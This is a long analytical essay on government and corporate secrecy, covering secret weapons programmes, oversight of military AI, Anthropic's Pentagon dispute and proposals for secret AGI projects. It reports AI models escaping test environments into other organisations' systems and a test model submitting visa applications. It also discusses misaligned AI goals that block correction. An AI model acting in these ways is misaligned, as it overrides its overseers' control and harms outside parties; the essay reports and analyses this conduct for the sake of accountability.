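Joseph and Poznansky infer from the Air Force's refusal what would have happened without the CIA. The refusal is good evidence that managers who see everything can turn down a very valuable idea. The evidence that secrecy saved the idea is weaker. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 changed how important and feasible American officials thought satellites were. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as a separate case, but Eisenhower approved CORONA during that period. He also knew what he was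 approving, so CORONA was not a pilot that a researcher hid from the person in charge. The Air Force's version was classified too, so the case compares two degrees of secrecy and provides little evidence of how the satellite would have fared in public debate.

### The record of secret weapons

The F-117 stealth fighter is probably the best example in favor of secret weapons development. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) reports that Lockheed took 20 months to go from contract to first flight with a prototype, and 31 months with the F-117 itself. Westwick attributes the speed partly to secrecy, which kept away auditors, procurement officers and most of Congress, and sheltered a small team from the larger company's bureaucracy. Iraq did not shoot down any F-117s in the 1991 Gulf War.

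Secrecy was not the only factor, however. The military had paid for research on radar scattering since the 1950s, and some of that work was unclassified. DARPA and the Air Force also made Lockheed and Northrop compete, which put pressure on both teams even though few outsiders could criticise them. DARPA kept the two apart, with one important exception. Its managers liked a Lockheed proposal for an all-wing aircraft and dropped hints about it to Northrop, which later used the idea for the B-2 bomber. Strictly applying the secrecy rules would have prevented this.

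Westwick also reports that security added perhaps 15 per cent to the price of the B-2, and that classification separated its designers from the workers who built it. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that developed the F-117, wanted to protect technology but, Collier reports, warned against using secrecy to hide mistakes or block outside oversight.

The Navy's A-12 stealth attack aircraft, whose cancellation led to more than two decades of litigation, was a clear case of secrecy protecting an error. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) gives an insider's account. Abba's Pentagon office routinely checked contractors' cost data on large projects, but the A-12 programme was so highly classified that the office could not see its data until 26 March 1990, during a review of four aircraft. One of the office's analysts reported that day that the contract was a disaster. Gary Christle, who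 ran the office, looked at the data himself and concluded that costs would exceed the contract's ceiling by at least $1 billion.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), a Navy analyst had already warned in 1989 that the A-12's cost overrun could reach $200 million, and that October the Pentagon comptroller's staff put it at $500 million. The programme manager replaced the Navy analyst's estimate with a lower one in his reports. Officials shelved the comptroller's warning because, one of the comptroller's analysts said, "no one agreed with us".

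John Betti, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, heard Christle's estimate on 4 April. He thought Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and relied instead on assurances from the Navy and the contractors. On 26 April Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that development would stay within the ceiling. On 1 June the contractors told the Navy that development would exceed the ceiling, according to *Navy's A-12 Avenger*, from Congress's auditors at GAO. Cheney cancelled the aircraft the following January. By then the government had spent almost $2.7 billion on the contract, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991).

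Secrecy did damage here by keeping experienced critics out for two years and then giving Betti a reason to discount them as newcomers. Abba worked for Christle and admired him, but the dates and figures in the other accounts support Abba's account. Other causes were the contractors' lack of experience with composite materials, their distrust of each other, and a fixed-price contract that left no room for unexpected problems. Open programmes also overrun, which is why the Pentagon had given Abba's office the job of analysing programmes independently.

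Cummings's *The double-edged sword of secrecy in military weapon development* compares two cruise missiles that began in the same joint programme and had nearly identical missions, the Navy's Tomahawk and the Air Force's Conventional Air-Launched Cruise Missile. The Tomahawk, developed with relatively little secrecy, became the military's "weapon of choice", while the more secret Air Force missile fared quite differently. Cummings takes this as a lesson for future weapons programmes. The comparison isolates the effect of secrecy better than a single success or failure would, but two missiles can differ in many other ways, including which service wanted them and what carried them. Engel's *The Politics of Naval Innovation* explains the Tomahawk's development mainly through politics.

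Harrison calls the record of classified programmes mixed. He cites CORONA, the F-117 and the SR-71 spy plane, but also a newer satellite programme, Future Imagery Architecture. The government cancelled that programme's optical satellite in 2005 after cost overruns and technical problems, at a reported loss of $4 billion.

### The programmes nobody knows about

All these judgements rely on programmes that outsiders have heard of, which are unlikely to be typical. A government has to reveal an aircraft eventually if it wants to use it widely, and it may be glad to advertise a success, but it can cancel a failed project early and never mention it. Suppose that 10 out of 100 secret programmes succeed, and that the public eventually learns of eight successes and four failures. Secret programmes would then appear to succeed two-thirds of the time, when only a tenth of them do.

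The evidence can also be biased toward failures, because scandals and large losses attract investigators, as MKULTRA and the A-12 did, while a successful device for reading an enemy's messages may stay secret for as long as it works. Nobody outside the system can tell which bias is larger. This is a particular problem for Joseph and Poznansky's model, which predicts many quiet failures for every great success, because historians are least likely to find the quiet failures.

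A government could largely solve this problem without revealing any secrets. An auditor with a security clearance could compare all secret programmes of a given size and type with similar open ones, using records like those in the secretary of defense's reports on special access programmes. The auditor could then publish only the average cost overrun, average delay and cancellation rate.

### Whether cleared critics can replace open ones

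The A-12 shows that a few cleared critics can be very good at finding certain errors. Christle's office found a billion-dollar error in about a day, but it lacked early access and the power to make anyone respond. The Navy's inquiry afterwards recommended closing the gaps in oversight that security rules had caused and creating a pool of experts for special reviews. These experts would be more effective if they reported to someone outside the programme and if officials had to answer their objections before spending more money.

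Cleared critics are much less likely to supply unexpected ideas. A security office can admit a cost analyst because it knows that programmes need one. It would never have thought to admit a Soviet physicist like Ufimtsev, whose theory reached American engineers because he had published it. Cleared critics also depend on the government for their access, and often for their careers, so it is risky for them to attack an error that a powerful official is attached to.

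Cleared critics can replace open criticism of a programme's costs, schedule and test results fairly well, but not the wider scientific debate that the programme draws on. Kantrowitz's uncoupled open research would preserve much of that debate for weapons like missile defences, whose basic physics can be public while the designs stay secret. It would do little for research on dangerous pathogens, where the basic findings may be enough to show someone how to make one. A government has to rely almost entirely on cleared critics for that research, so it has the most reason to make them numerous and independent there.

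## Secret government work on artificial intelligence

The Pentagon analysts who caught the A-12's cost overrun were reading ordinary cost data. An artificial intelligence (AI) system may be harder to scrutinise. Even with full access to the system, including every parameter, a critic with security clearance may be unable to explain why it mistook one lorry for a missile launcher and ignored another, and the people who built it may not know either.

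### The double black box

The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this problem the "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. One box is the secrecy around national security decisions, and the other is the AI system, whose internal processes users and even programmers generally cannot follow. She explains in her Just Security summary, *The Double Black Box*, that outsiders will find decisions made with such a system harder to check, and that the officials who make these decisions will not fully understand them.

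Suppose a military system identifies a building as a weapons store, an officer approves a strike, and the building turns out to be a family's home. Investigators would want to know whether the strike was lawful and sensible, who was at fault, and why the officer approved it. AI complicates each of these questions. The strike's lawfulness may depend on whether the tool was fit for that use. The fault could lie with the officer, the contractor that trained the system, or whoever chose the data. The officer's reason may be that the system gave the building a high score.

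Deeks expects the usual overseers to struggle. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) highlights Deeks's prediction that government lawyers will have trouble tracing the data behind a system, especially if a private company trained it. Members of Congress may not know how much autonomy a weapon had, or whether analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also have little wish to investigate, since both parties think AI is the key to competing with China.

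Most of her remedies still depend on Congress. She proposes a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law. It would require regular reports and prompt notice of certain decisions, and ban AI from nuclear command and control. A new Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence would have a permanent staff, which would help with the lack of expertise Senator Rockefeller complained about in 2003. Within the executive branch, several agencies would jointly review high-risk tools, and an expert board with access to secrets would examine how agencies used them.

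She also wants the executive to be "radically" transparent about its policies. The military would explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions, how it tests the data, and how it trains people not to defer to the machine. This is close to Thompson's idea of debating the rules of secrecy in public, and it has the same weakness. Patel points out that the explanations could be boilerplate. For example, the Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify what is appropriate or who decides.

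Patel's most important objection is to the notice requirement. The existing rules for covert action and military operations are designed for separate events with a beginning and an end, like a raid. A system that helps to run a battlefield may produce suggestions constantly, and Congress would have to decide which of them deserved a notice. This is a serious problem for reporting on decisions but a smaller one for reporting on systems, because an agency puts a system into service on a particular date and later updates it or gives it a new task. Congress could require notice of those events without requiring it for each suggestion.

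Patel sees some reason for hope despite the agencies' secrecy, because Congress has forced disclosures before. It required officials to review important opinions of the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for possible declassification, and the public learned a good deal about how some programmes worked. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems each year, but not to publish the lists. Patel suggests publishing unclassified summaries. She also supports an expert board, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Such a board can be fragile, however. The oversight board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members.

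Martin Lederman of Georgetown University raised a more basic doubt at a panel on the book, reported in Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. He asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, really differs in kind from the other confidential techniques that intelligence agencies use. An experienced analyst can't fully explain her hunches either. In one respect AI is even easier to check. An inspector can have a model judge the same drone footage a thousand times with the light slightly changed and count its mistakes, which he can't do with an analyst. But he needs the model, realistic footage and records of what happened in the field, all of which the government controls. So the outer box, state secrecy, which legislators know how to open, is probably the bigger obstacle to oversight.

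Lederman and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, were more worried about the people inside the government. Lederman thought intelligence officials now had to give the president what he wanted or lose their jobs, so executive branch lawyers could no longer act as a check. Rozenshtein warned that a president could use AI to monitor whether officials followed his priorities. That would also make it riskier for them to object or go to the press.

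Deeks had hoped that technology companies would help to restrain the government, since it needs their expertise. By the time of the panel she was more pessimistic, because the companies seemed less interested in ethics than when she began writing. Patel had never found the idea convincing. The military's best-known AI programme and a lawsuit in 2026 provide some evidence of how much a company can restrain the government.

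### Project Maven

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software that would pick out objects such as vehicles and people, at first for the campaign against Islamic State. The project was only partly secret at the start. Work's memorandum was unclassified, and the department was publicly describing the project within three months, but it did not reveal that Google was helping to build the software.

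Maven was therefore a shallow secret, but Google's part in it was a deep one. In September 2017 a senior scientist at Google's cloud business advised colleagues to avoid mentioning AI in publicity about the contract. Many Google employees learned of the contract only from internal discussions in early 2018, and Gizmodo made it public that March. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

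The work continued after the protest, but other companies took it over, notably the data-analysis firm Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines several kinds of intelligence and suggests targets to commanders. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, took charge of much of the programme. In 2024 an official at US Central Command disclosed that Maven had helped to find targets for the air strikes of 2 February, when American forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that, by March 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was generating proposed targets for the war in Iran through the same system.

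The public knows what Maven is for, who supplies it and a few of the occasions on which the military used it, but much less about how well it works. An Army officer said in 2024 that soldiers in his unit correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, with worse results in snow. The software has probably improved since then. But the department has not published the figures most needed to judge the programme, such as how often Maven wrongly identifies a target in combat, how long officers spend checking its suggestions, and how many civilians have died because of its mistakes.

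Spending on military AI is growing. For fiscal year 2027 the Department of Defense requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, which connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. The request for classified research programmes is a separate figure of similar size, though the two may overlap. A classified budget line may fund AI that outsiders don't know about, and even when a system's cost is public, its error rate can be secret.

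### A contractor's limits on the military

Unlike Google, which chose to leave Maven, Anthropic tried to keep supplying the military while maintaining two limits on how the military could use Claude. The facts are unusually well documented because Anthropic sued, many of them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

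American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

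In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it did not, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. As the judge later noted, the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that national security depended on the company.

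Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

The courts have since disagreed, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the narrower law. She found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views and denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also blocked the president's ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

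On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that the law applies even to a company with noble motives, and that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at saboteurs, not at a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

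In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The second designation remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

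Deeks's second black box, the opacity of the AI itself, helped the executive. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Neomi Rao, one of the majority judges, called the AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The majority later accepted that the department had to worry about what Anthropic might train into each new version of Claude. That is a real concern for an army that depends on software it cannot inspect. But the government had conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If opacity justifies excluding one supplier, it justifies excluding any of them, and the choice depends on which company the secretary trusts.

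Anthropic was a weak check on the military even before the dispute. It could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The version for national security users recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. According to press reports in the court record, the company raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The Pentagon cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic would disable its software, a response that is unlikely to encourage other contractors to ask questions.

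Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects to relying on companies on democratic grounds, because nobody elected Amodei and a different chief executive might refuse to support policies that voters had chosen. He compares Anthropic to an aircraft maker that sells the military a fighter and then tells it which missions to fly. He still thought Anthropic's limits were reasonable and the Pentagon's threat was extreme, and he later filed a brief supporting the company. He also predicted, a week before it happened, that the government would get its AI from someone else if Anthropic held firm.

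The terms OpenAI accepted are weaker in one important way. As Tillipman explains, they permit any lawful use and define the limits by existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The word "intentionally" leaves open to dispute whether the amendment covers information on Americans that the system collects incidentally. If the company thinks the government has broken the agreement, it can generally get a remedy only months or years later.

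OpenAI places more weight on technical controls. It says that the models run only on its own cloud service, that its software can check for forbidden uses, and that cleared staff are involved. Tillipman thinks these controls may be the most meaningful protection, because they can stop misuse as it happens. Their future is doubtful, though, since Hegseth told the department in his AI strategy to prefer models without such constraints. Withdrawing the product might not work either. According to the Washington Post, officials were prepared to use government powers to keep Claude until they had a replacement.

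Companies have had more success in raising an alarm. OpenAI changed its terms within days because employees, customers and outside lawyers had read about them as a result of Anthropic's refusal to sign similar ones. Google's employees drew similar attention to Maven. Both times, the public learned roughly what the government wanted from a contractor, but the work went ahead with another company.

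Rozenshtein and Tillipman both conclude that legislators should set the rules. The European Union's AI Act sets such rules but exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, national security is the responsibility of member states, and international law is a better framework for military AI. A model that a company sells to both hospitals and armies still has to meet the Act's requirements, but a targeting system built only for an army does not. Europeans worried about such a system have to rely on national overseers, and the six-country study found that overseers in France and Germany could not promptly review a particular autonomous cyber operation.

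### Making private research secret

So far the government has bought AI that companies had already built. It might one day want to stop a company from revealing how to build a more powerful system. An ordinary classification order is not enough, because it does not cover a company's own work. A willing company can agree by contract, before the work begins, to keep it secret, but the government needs a statute to compel an unwilling one.

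The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, is the most far-reaching precedent. It defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that the government has removed from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without any official deciding that it is dangerous. On the face of the statute, this includes a new bomb design that a physicist works out on her own, with no government money. The rule is hard to reconcile with accountability, because no official has to justify making the information secret.

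The government tested the rule in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He had worked out the design from unclassified books, interviews and visits to nuclear plants, and he wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that the article contained restricted data, whatever Morland's sources.

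Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction that March. He recognised how rare such orders were, but feared that mistakenly ruling for Morland could contribute to nuclear war, after which freedom of the press would be of little use. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The magazine then published the article. No higher court ever decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to a private citizen's own work.

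A born-secret law for AI would face larger practical problems. In 1946 the American government controlled most of the relevant nuclear knowledge and nearly all of the materials, whereas AI researchers work all over the world and have been publishing for decades. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that the spread of modern methods since 2017 is irreversible, and that trying to restrict them would probably fail and hold back American research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, writes in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, that the leading companies now keep their most important new algorithms to themselves. If he is right, a law could still cover the latest advances while few people know them. But legislators would have to define the secret category in advance, and a phrase like "methods for training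 advanced AI" could easily cover a mathematician's work on optimisation.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies inspect patent applications. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention might harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep it secret. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can claim compensation for their losses, but they risk prison if they disobey. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, many of them renewals of old ones. Some apply to inventions that the government neither owns nor paid for.

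In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act for a device that encrypted data. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. The case shows that the act can reach computing work that began outside government, and that public protest can be an effective defence for an inventor with a university's support. However, the act would be a poor tool for controlling AI companies because it depends on someone applying for a patent, and a company can instead protect a training method as a trade secret.

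Any of these laws would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which makes it very difficult for the government to stop someone from publishing. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A paper on a new way to train AI would rarely meet that standard, because other researchers would still have to build the system.

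Software is a harder case. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the source code of an encryption program was protected expression, but the court withdrew the opinion to reconsider the case and never issued another. An AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, are less like ordinary speech than source code is, because people cannot read them and anyone who has them can run the model. A court might well allow Congress to restrict the weights of a dangerous model but not the theory behind it. The Fifth Amendment would probably require the government to pay a company for any property it took.

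The Anthropic litigation suggests that a government might not need such a law, because it can threaten a company's contracts, its partners' contracts and its reputation. Judge Lin held that the First and Fifth Amendments also limit such pressure, but the appeals court gave the secretary much more freedom. A company that depends on government work may agree to secrecy long before anyone challenges the pressure as unconstitutional.

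### A state project to build advanced AI

Some people want to go further and bring the leading companies' research into a national project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

Aschenbrenner had predicted such a project that June. He expects AI research to lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, which he thinks would decide the military balance between countries. He argues that a startup could not protect superintelligence from Chinese spies and that commercial competition would tempt companies to rush past safety problems. He also thinks a private chief executive should not control superintelligence, just as one should not control a nuclear arsenal.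 He imagines the companies merging, more or less voluntarily, into something like a defence contractor, with a core team of a few hundred researchers in a secure location. Civilian uses would follow once the initial danger had passed. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but plainly regards it as the least bad option.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, written for the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) make a similar case after a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and think the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does. They want new data centres with security built in from the start, and a project that would also disrupt rivals' projects. They also warn that superintelligence may be impossible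 to control.

Security is the strongest part of both arguments, but the Manhattan Project lost its bomb design to Soviet spies. A government project might protect AI better than a startup does, but still not well enough to preserve a lead.

Aschenbrenner's own predictions about AI weaken his argument for trusting the government with superintelligence. He argues that laws, courts and generals' willingness to refuse illegal orders have kept the American military in check. But he also expects AI to do most of the laboratories' work, so that a chief executive could seize power without employees' cooperation. The same would be true of a government project. If AI takes over work that now needs thousands of soldiers and officials, a president who gives an illegal order has fewer people to persuade, and the government loses one of the checks Aschenbrenner relies on.

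Chessen and Martell, who was the Pentagon's first chief AI officer, prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model. Each cost about 0.4 per cent of national output a year, which would be about $100 billion today, but Apollo was public and led by civilians. They think that AGI will be useful in too many fields to resemble a single weapon, so the country that applies it most widely will gain the most. Their programme would pay for education, energy, safety research and uses such as health care. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power, make the public suspicious and encourage a race with China that America might lose.

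Their case is persuasive if AI's benefits come from widespread use, but much less so if a short lead in one laboratory is decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes. An Apollo-style programme would also have secrets. Chessen and Martell accept that the most expensive models will be national assets that need protection from theft, so someone would have to decide what to protect and answer for those decisions.

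The three proposals contain little about oversight. The table compares what they provide for each of the five parts of accountability. "Defence project" refers to Aschenbrenner's proposal, and "secured project" refers to Gladstone AI's, as its executive summary describes it.

| Part of accountability | Defence project | Secured project | Apollo-style programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Key officials, confirmed by the Senate | People in a chain of command like that for nuclear weapons | Civilian leaders |
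| To whom | Congress, with allies as a further check | Unspecified, though there must be "democratic accountability" | The public, but no particular body |
| For what | Unspecified | Preventing misuse | Safety and practical benefits |
| When | When Congress confirms officials and votes money | Before anyone uses the technology | While the programme is under way |
| Sanction | Refusing money or an appointment | Preventing one person or group from acting alone | Loss of public trust |

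Aschenbrenner's provisions are the most specific, although he mentions Senate confirmation only in a footnote. He wants to avoid repeating the Manhattan Project, which he says Congress did not know about. A few congressional leaders did know, but they did more to protect the secret than to question the project. Confirmation hearings would let senators reject an unsuitable director, but would not help a senator who learned a year later that the AI project had ignored a failed safety test.

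Harris and Harris want to ensure that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. Copying the nuclear chain of command would not ensure this, because in the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Other people have to confirm that the order is genuine and carry it out, but no one has a legal right to veto it. A similar system for AI would protect against a rogue officer or engineer but do little about a reckless president. To meet Harris and Harris's goal, the project would need a rule that someone outside the executive must agree before certain uses. Their paper also shows how hard an informed public debate would be, because they have blacked out part of the passage on what the project's AI would be for.

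The Apollo model is strongest on public information, which would let outside scientists criticise the work and voters form an opinion of it. It is weakest when officials ignore the criticism, because Chessen and Martell do not name a body with the power to stop the work. Congress could stop a project by withdrawing its funding, as it did with Total Information Awareness.

All three would benefit from something like Deeks's joint committee, with its own technical staff. Speed would be the main difficulty. Aschenbrenner expects the situation to change every week at the critical stage, and a decision to delay a training run for safety might be needed within days. The 30 days' notice that Congress gets of a new special access programme would be too slow, and so would an annual report. The committee would need cleared engineers working inside the project, with the right to see test results as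 soon as the project's managers do and to report them to Congress without asking permission.

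## Secret research inside AI companies

Private companies have built the leading AI models and done much of the research in secret. The argument that secret programmes need public consent concerns people who hold public power. An AI company's managers answer to a board, and their money comes from investors and customers, so it is not obvious that they owe anyone else an explanation.

### Whether companies owe the public an account

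Several reasons for holding officials to account do not apply to companies. A company does not act in citizens' names and cannot tax them. Mokrosinska's stockbroker had to explain himself because the money was his client's, but an AI company mostly spends its investors' money. People can stop using a chatbot they distrust, but they cannot opt out of being governed. Requiring a company to publish its methods would also give them to competitors who had paid nothing to develop them.

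But people who avoid a product can still be harmed by what others do with it. Someone who has never used a chatbot may fall ill if a terrorist uses one to make a pathogen. Some political theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Taken literally, this "all-affected principle" is far too broad, since it would give a baker a vote on whether a rival may open next door. It is more plausible for serious dangers that people cannot avoid, and democracies already treat some companies this way. A drug company must show a regulator its trial results before it sells a drug, while the regulator keeps the manufacturing process confidential. The company answers to the regulator, which answers to elected politicians.

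The case for accountability therefore applies more narrowly to companies. A government has to justify its use of power even when it hurts nobody, while a company mainly has to justify the risks it imposes on others. The public has a good claim to know what an AI model can do and how it performed in safety tests, but a much weaker claim to know how the company trained it. These kinds of information are sometimes hard to separate, because the training method may be what makes the model dangerous.

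Drug regulation also depends on companies earning little from a drug until they sell it. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without selling it, so a regulator who waits for the sale may act too late.

### What companies keep to themselves

AI companies used to publish much more about how they trained their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the computing power used and how the company built the training dataset. OpenAI cited competition and safety.

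Companies also have models that the public cannot use. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent part of the seven months before announcing it on testing. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months, so this time the public knew about the capability before it could use it.

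Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in 2025 that companies typically announce a leading capability three to nine months after it first exists. GPT-4 fits that range, but it is only one example, and companies choose which dates to reveal.

More recent evidence of the gap is indirect. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The agencies cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The scheme makes sense only if companies have powerful models ready well before the public can use them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case before the White House's new AI task force, in October, was a test model at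 Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. A model can evidently affect the outside world while its makers are still testing it.

A long gap can be justified, because careful testing takes time. It is more worrying if a company uses the unreleased model to build the next one. Suppose a company is always six months ahead of what it has announced, and its AI then doubles the speed of its research. The gap is still six months, but the unannounced progress would once have taken a year.

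AI companies' unreleased models are a shallow secret, because people outside the companies know that such models exist. It would be a deep secret if one of those models could already do the company's research without human help and nobody outside the company had reason to suspect it.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* is about that kind of deep secret. By AGI he means AI that matches even the best humans, and he argues roughly as follows:

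1. There is a good chance that a company will build AGI before the end of the decade.
2. Its leaders will hide this for months while they use the AGI to speed up their own research. They will fear a public backlash, competitors who race harder, and anyone who might shut them down.
3. They will tell the president, however. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already shared the secret would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.
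4. Only a few dozen people will therefore check whether the AI is safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide what to do about their findings.
5. That group will probably approve an AI whose goals are not the intended ones.
6. Even if the AI does what it is told, the group will have unprecedented power over everyone else.

The fourth step follows fairly directly from the second, because each outside expert is another person who might leak. The decisions would still be hard. For example, the group might have to choose whether to spend a lot of time and money retraining a model that seemed to be behaving well, just so that people could monitor its reasoning.

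For the fifth step, Kokotajlo divides faults in an AI's goals into those that lead it to stop people from noticing and fixing the fault, and those that do not. He expects hurried development to produce a few of the first kind, and thinks that even one could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its makers. He points out that SpaceX's test rockets still blow up, although the company understands them far better than anyone understands AI.

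The sixth step could happen without wicked leaders. Executives who had made reckless decisions might fear being put on trial if they gave up control, and might ask their AI how to avoid being tried.

The second step is a forecast, and later events have partly contradicted it. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). But companies have less to gain from hiding a model's entry into another organisation's systems, which that organisation may notice, than from hiding a breakthrough inside their own data centres, which has no outside victim to report it.

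Kokotajlo used to think openness would make AI more dangerous by speeding up the race. He now believes competitors are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. He wants chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret, and companies to publish their best internal test results once their models pass a certain level. Companies would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. Each company would also publish its reasons for thinking it was not endangering the public, and its employees could criticise those reasons openly without permission. The model weights would stay secret, so this is a form of targeted disclosure.

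He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for problems. He also admits that the same few people would still make the decisions. His proposals would provide the explanation that accountability requires, but they would give outsiders no new way to stop a company that ignores them.

### Objections to openness

One commenter on the essay thought that internal test results and access to unreleased models would help competitors a great deal, because they could learn which lines of research worked, raise money more easily and train their own models on the outputs. Another replied that people in the industry mostly know what is going on already. On this view, the important question is whether companies would spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind.

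Nobody in the exchange had evidence on that question. The critic added that careful companies may also be the best at keeping secrets, in which case a rule forcing every company to share would help reckless companies most.

The worry about misuse got a better answer. The critic noted that AI companies do not give academics versions of their models without the usual safeguards, which was discouraging. Others suggested monitoring the outside researchers, and the critic accepted that this could work well if people also audited about one transcript in a thousand with AI's help. Ten thousand known researchers are much easier to monitor than the general public.

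Another objection was that openness would not spread power, because whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent AI will rule, and nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity into those goals. That may be true, but openness can be useful without solving that problem. Congress is bad at finding out what everybody wants, but it still stopped Total Information Awareness after people told it what they objected to.

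### Opening all AI research

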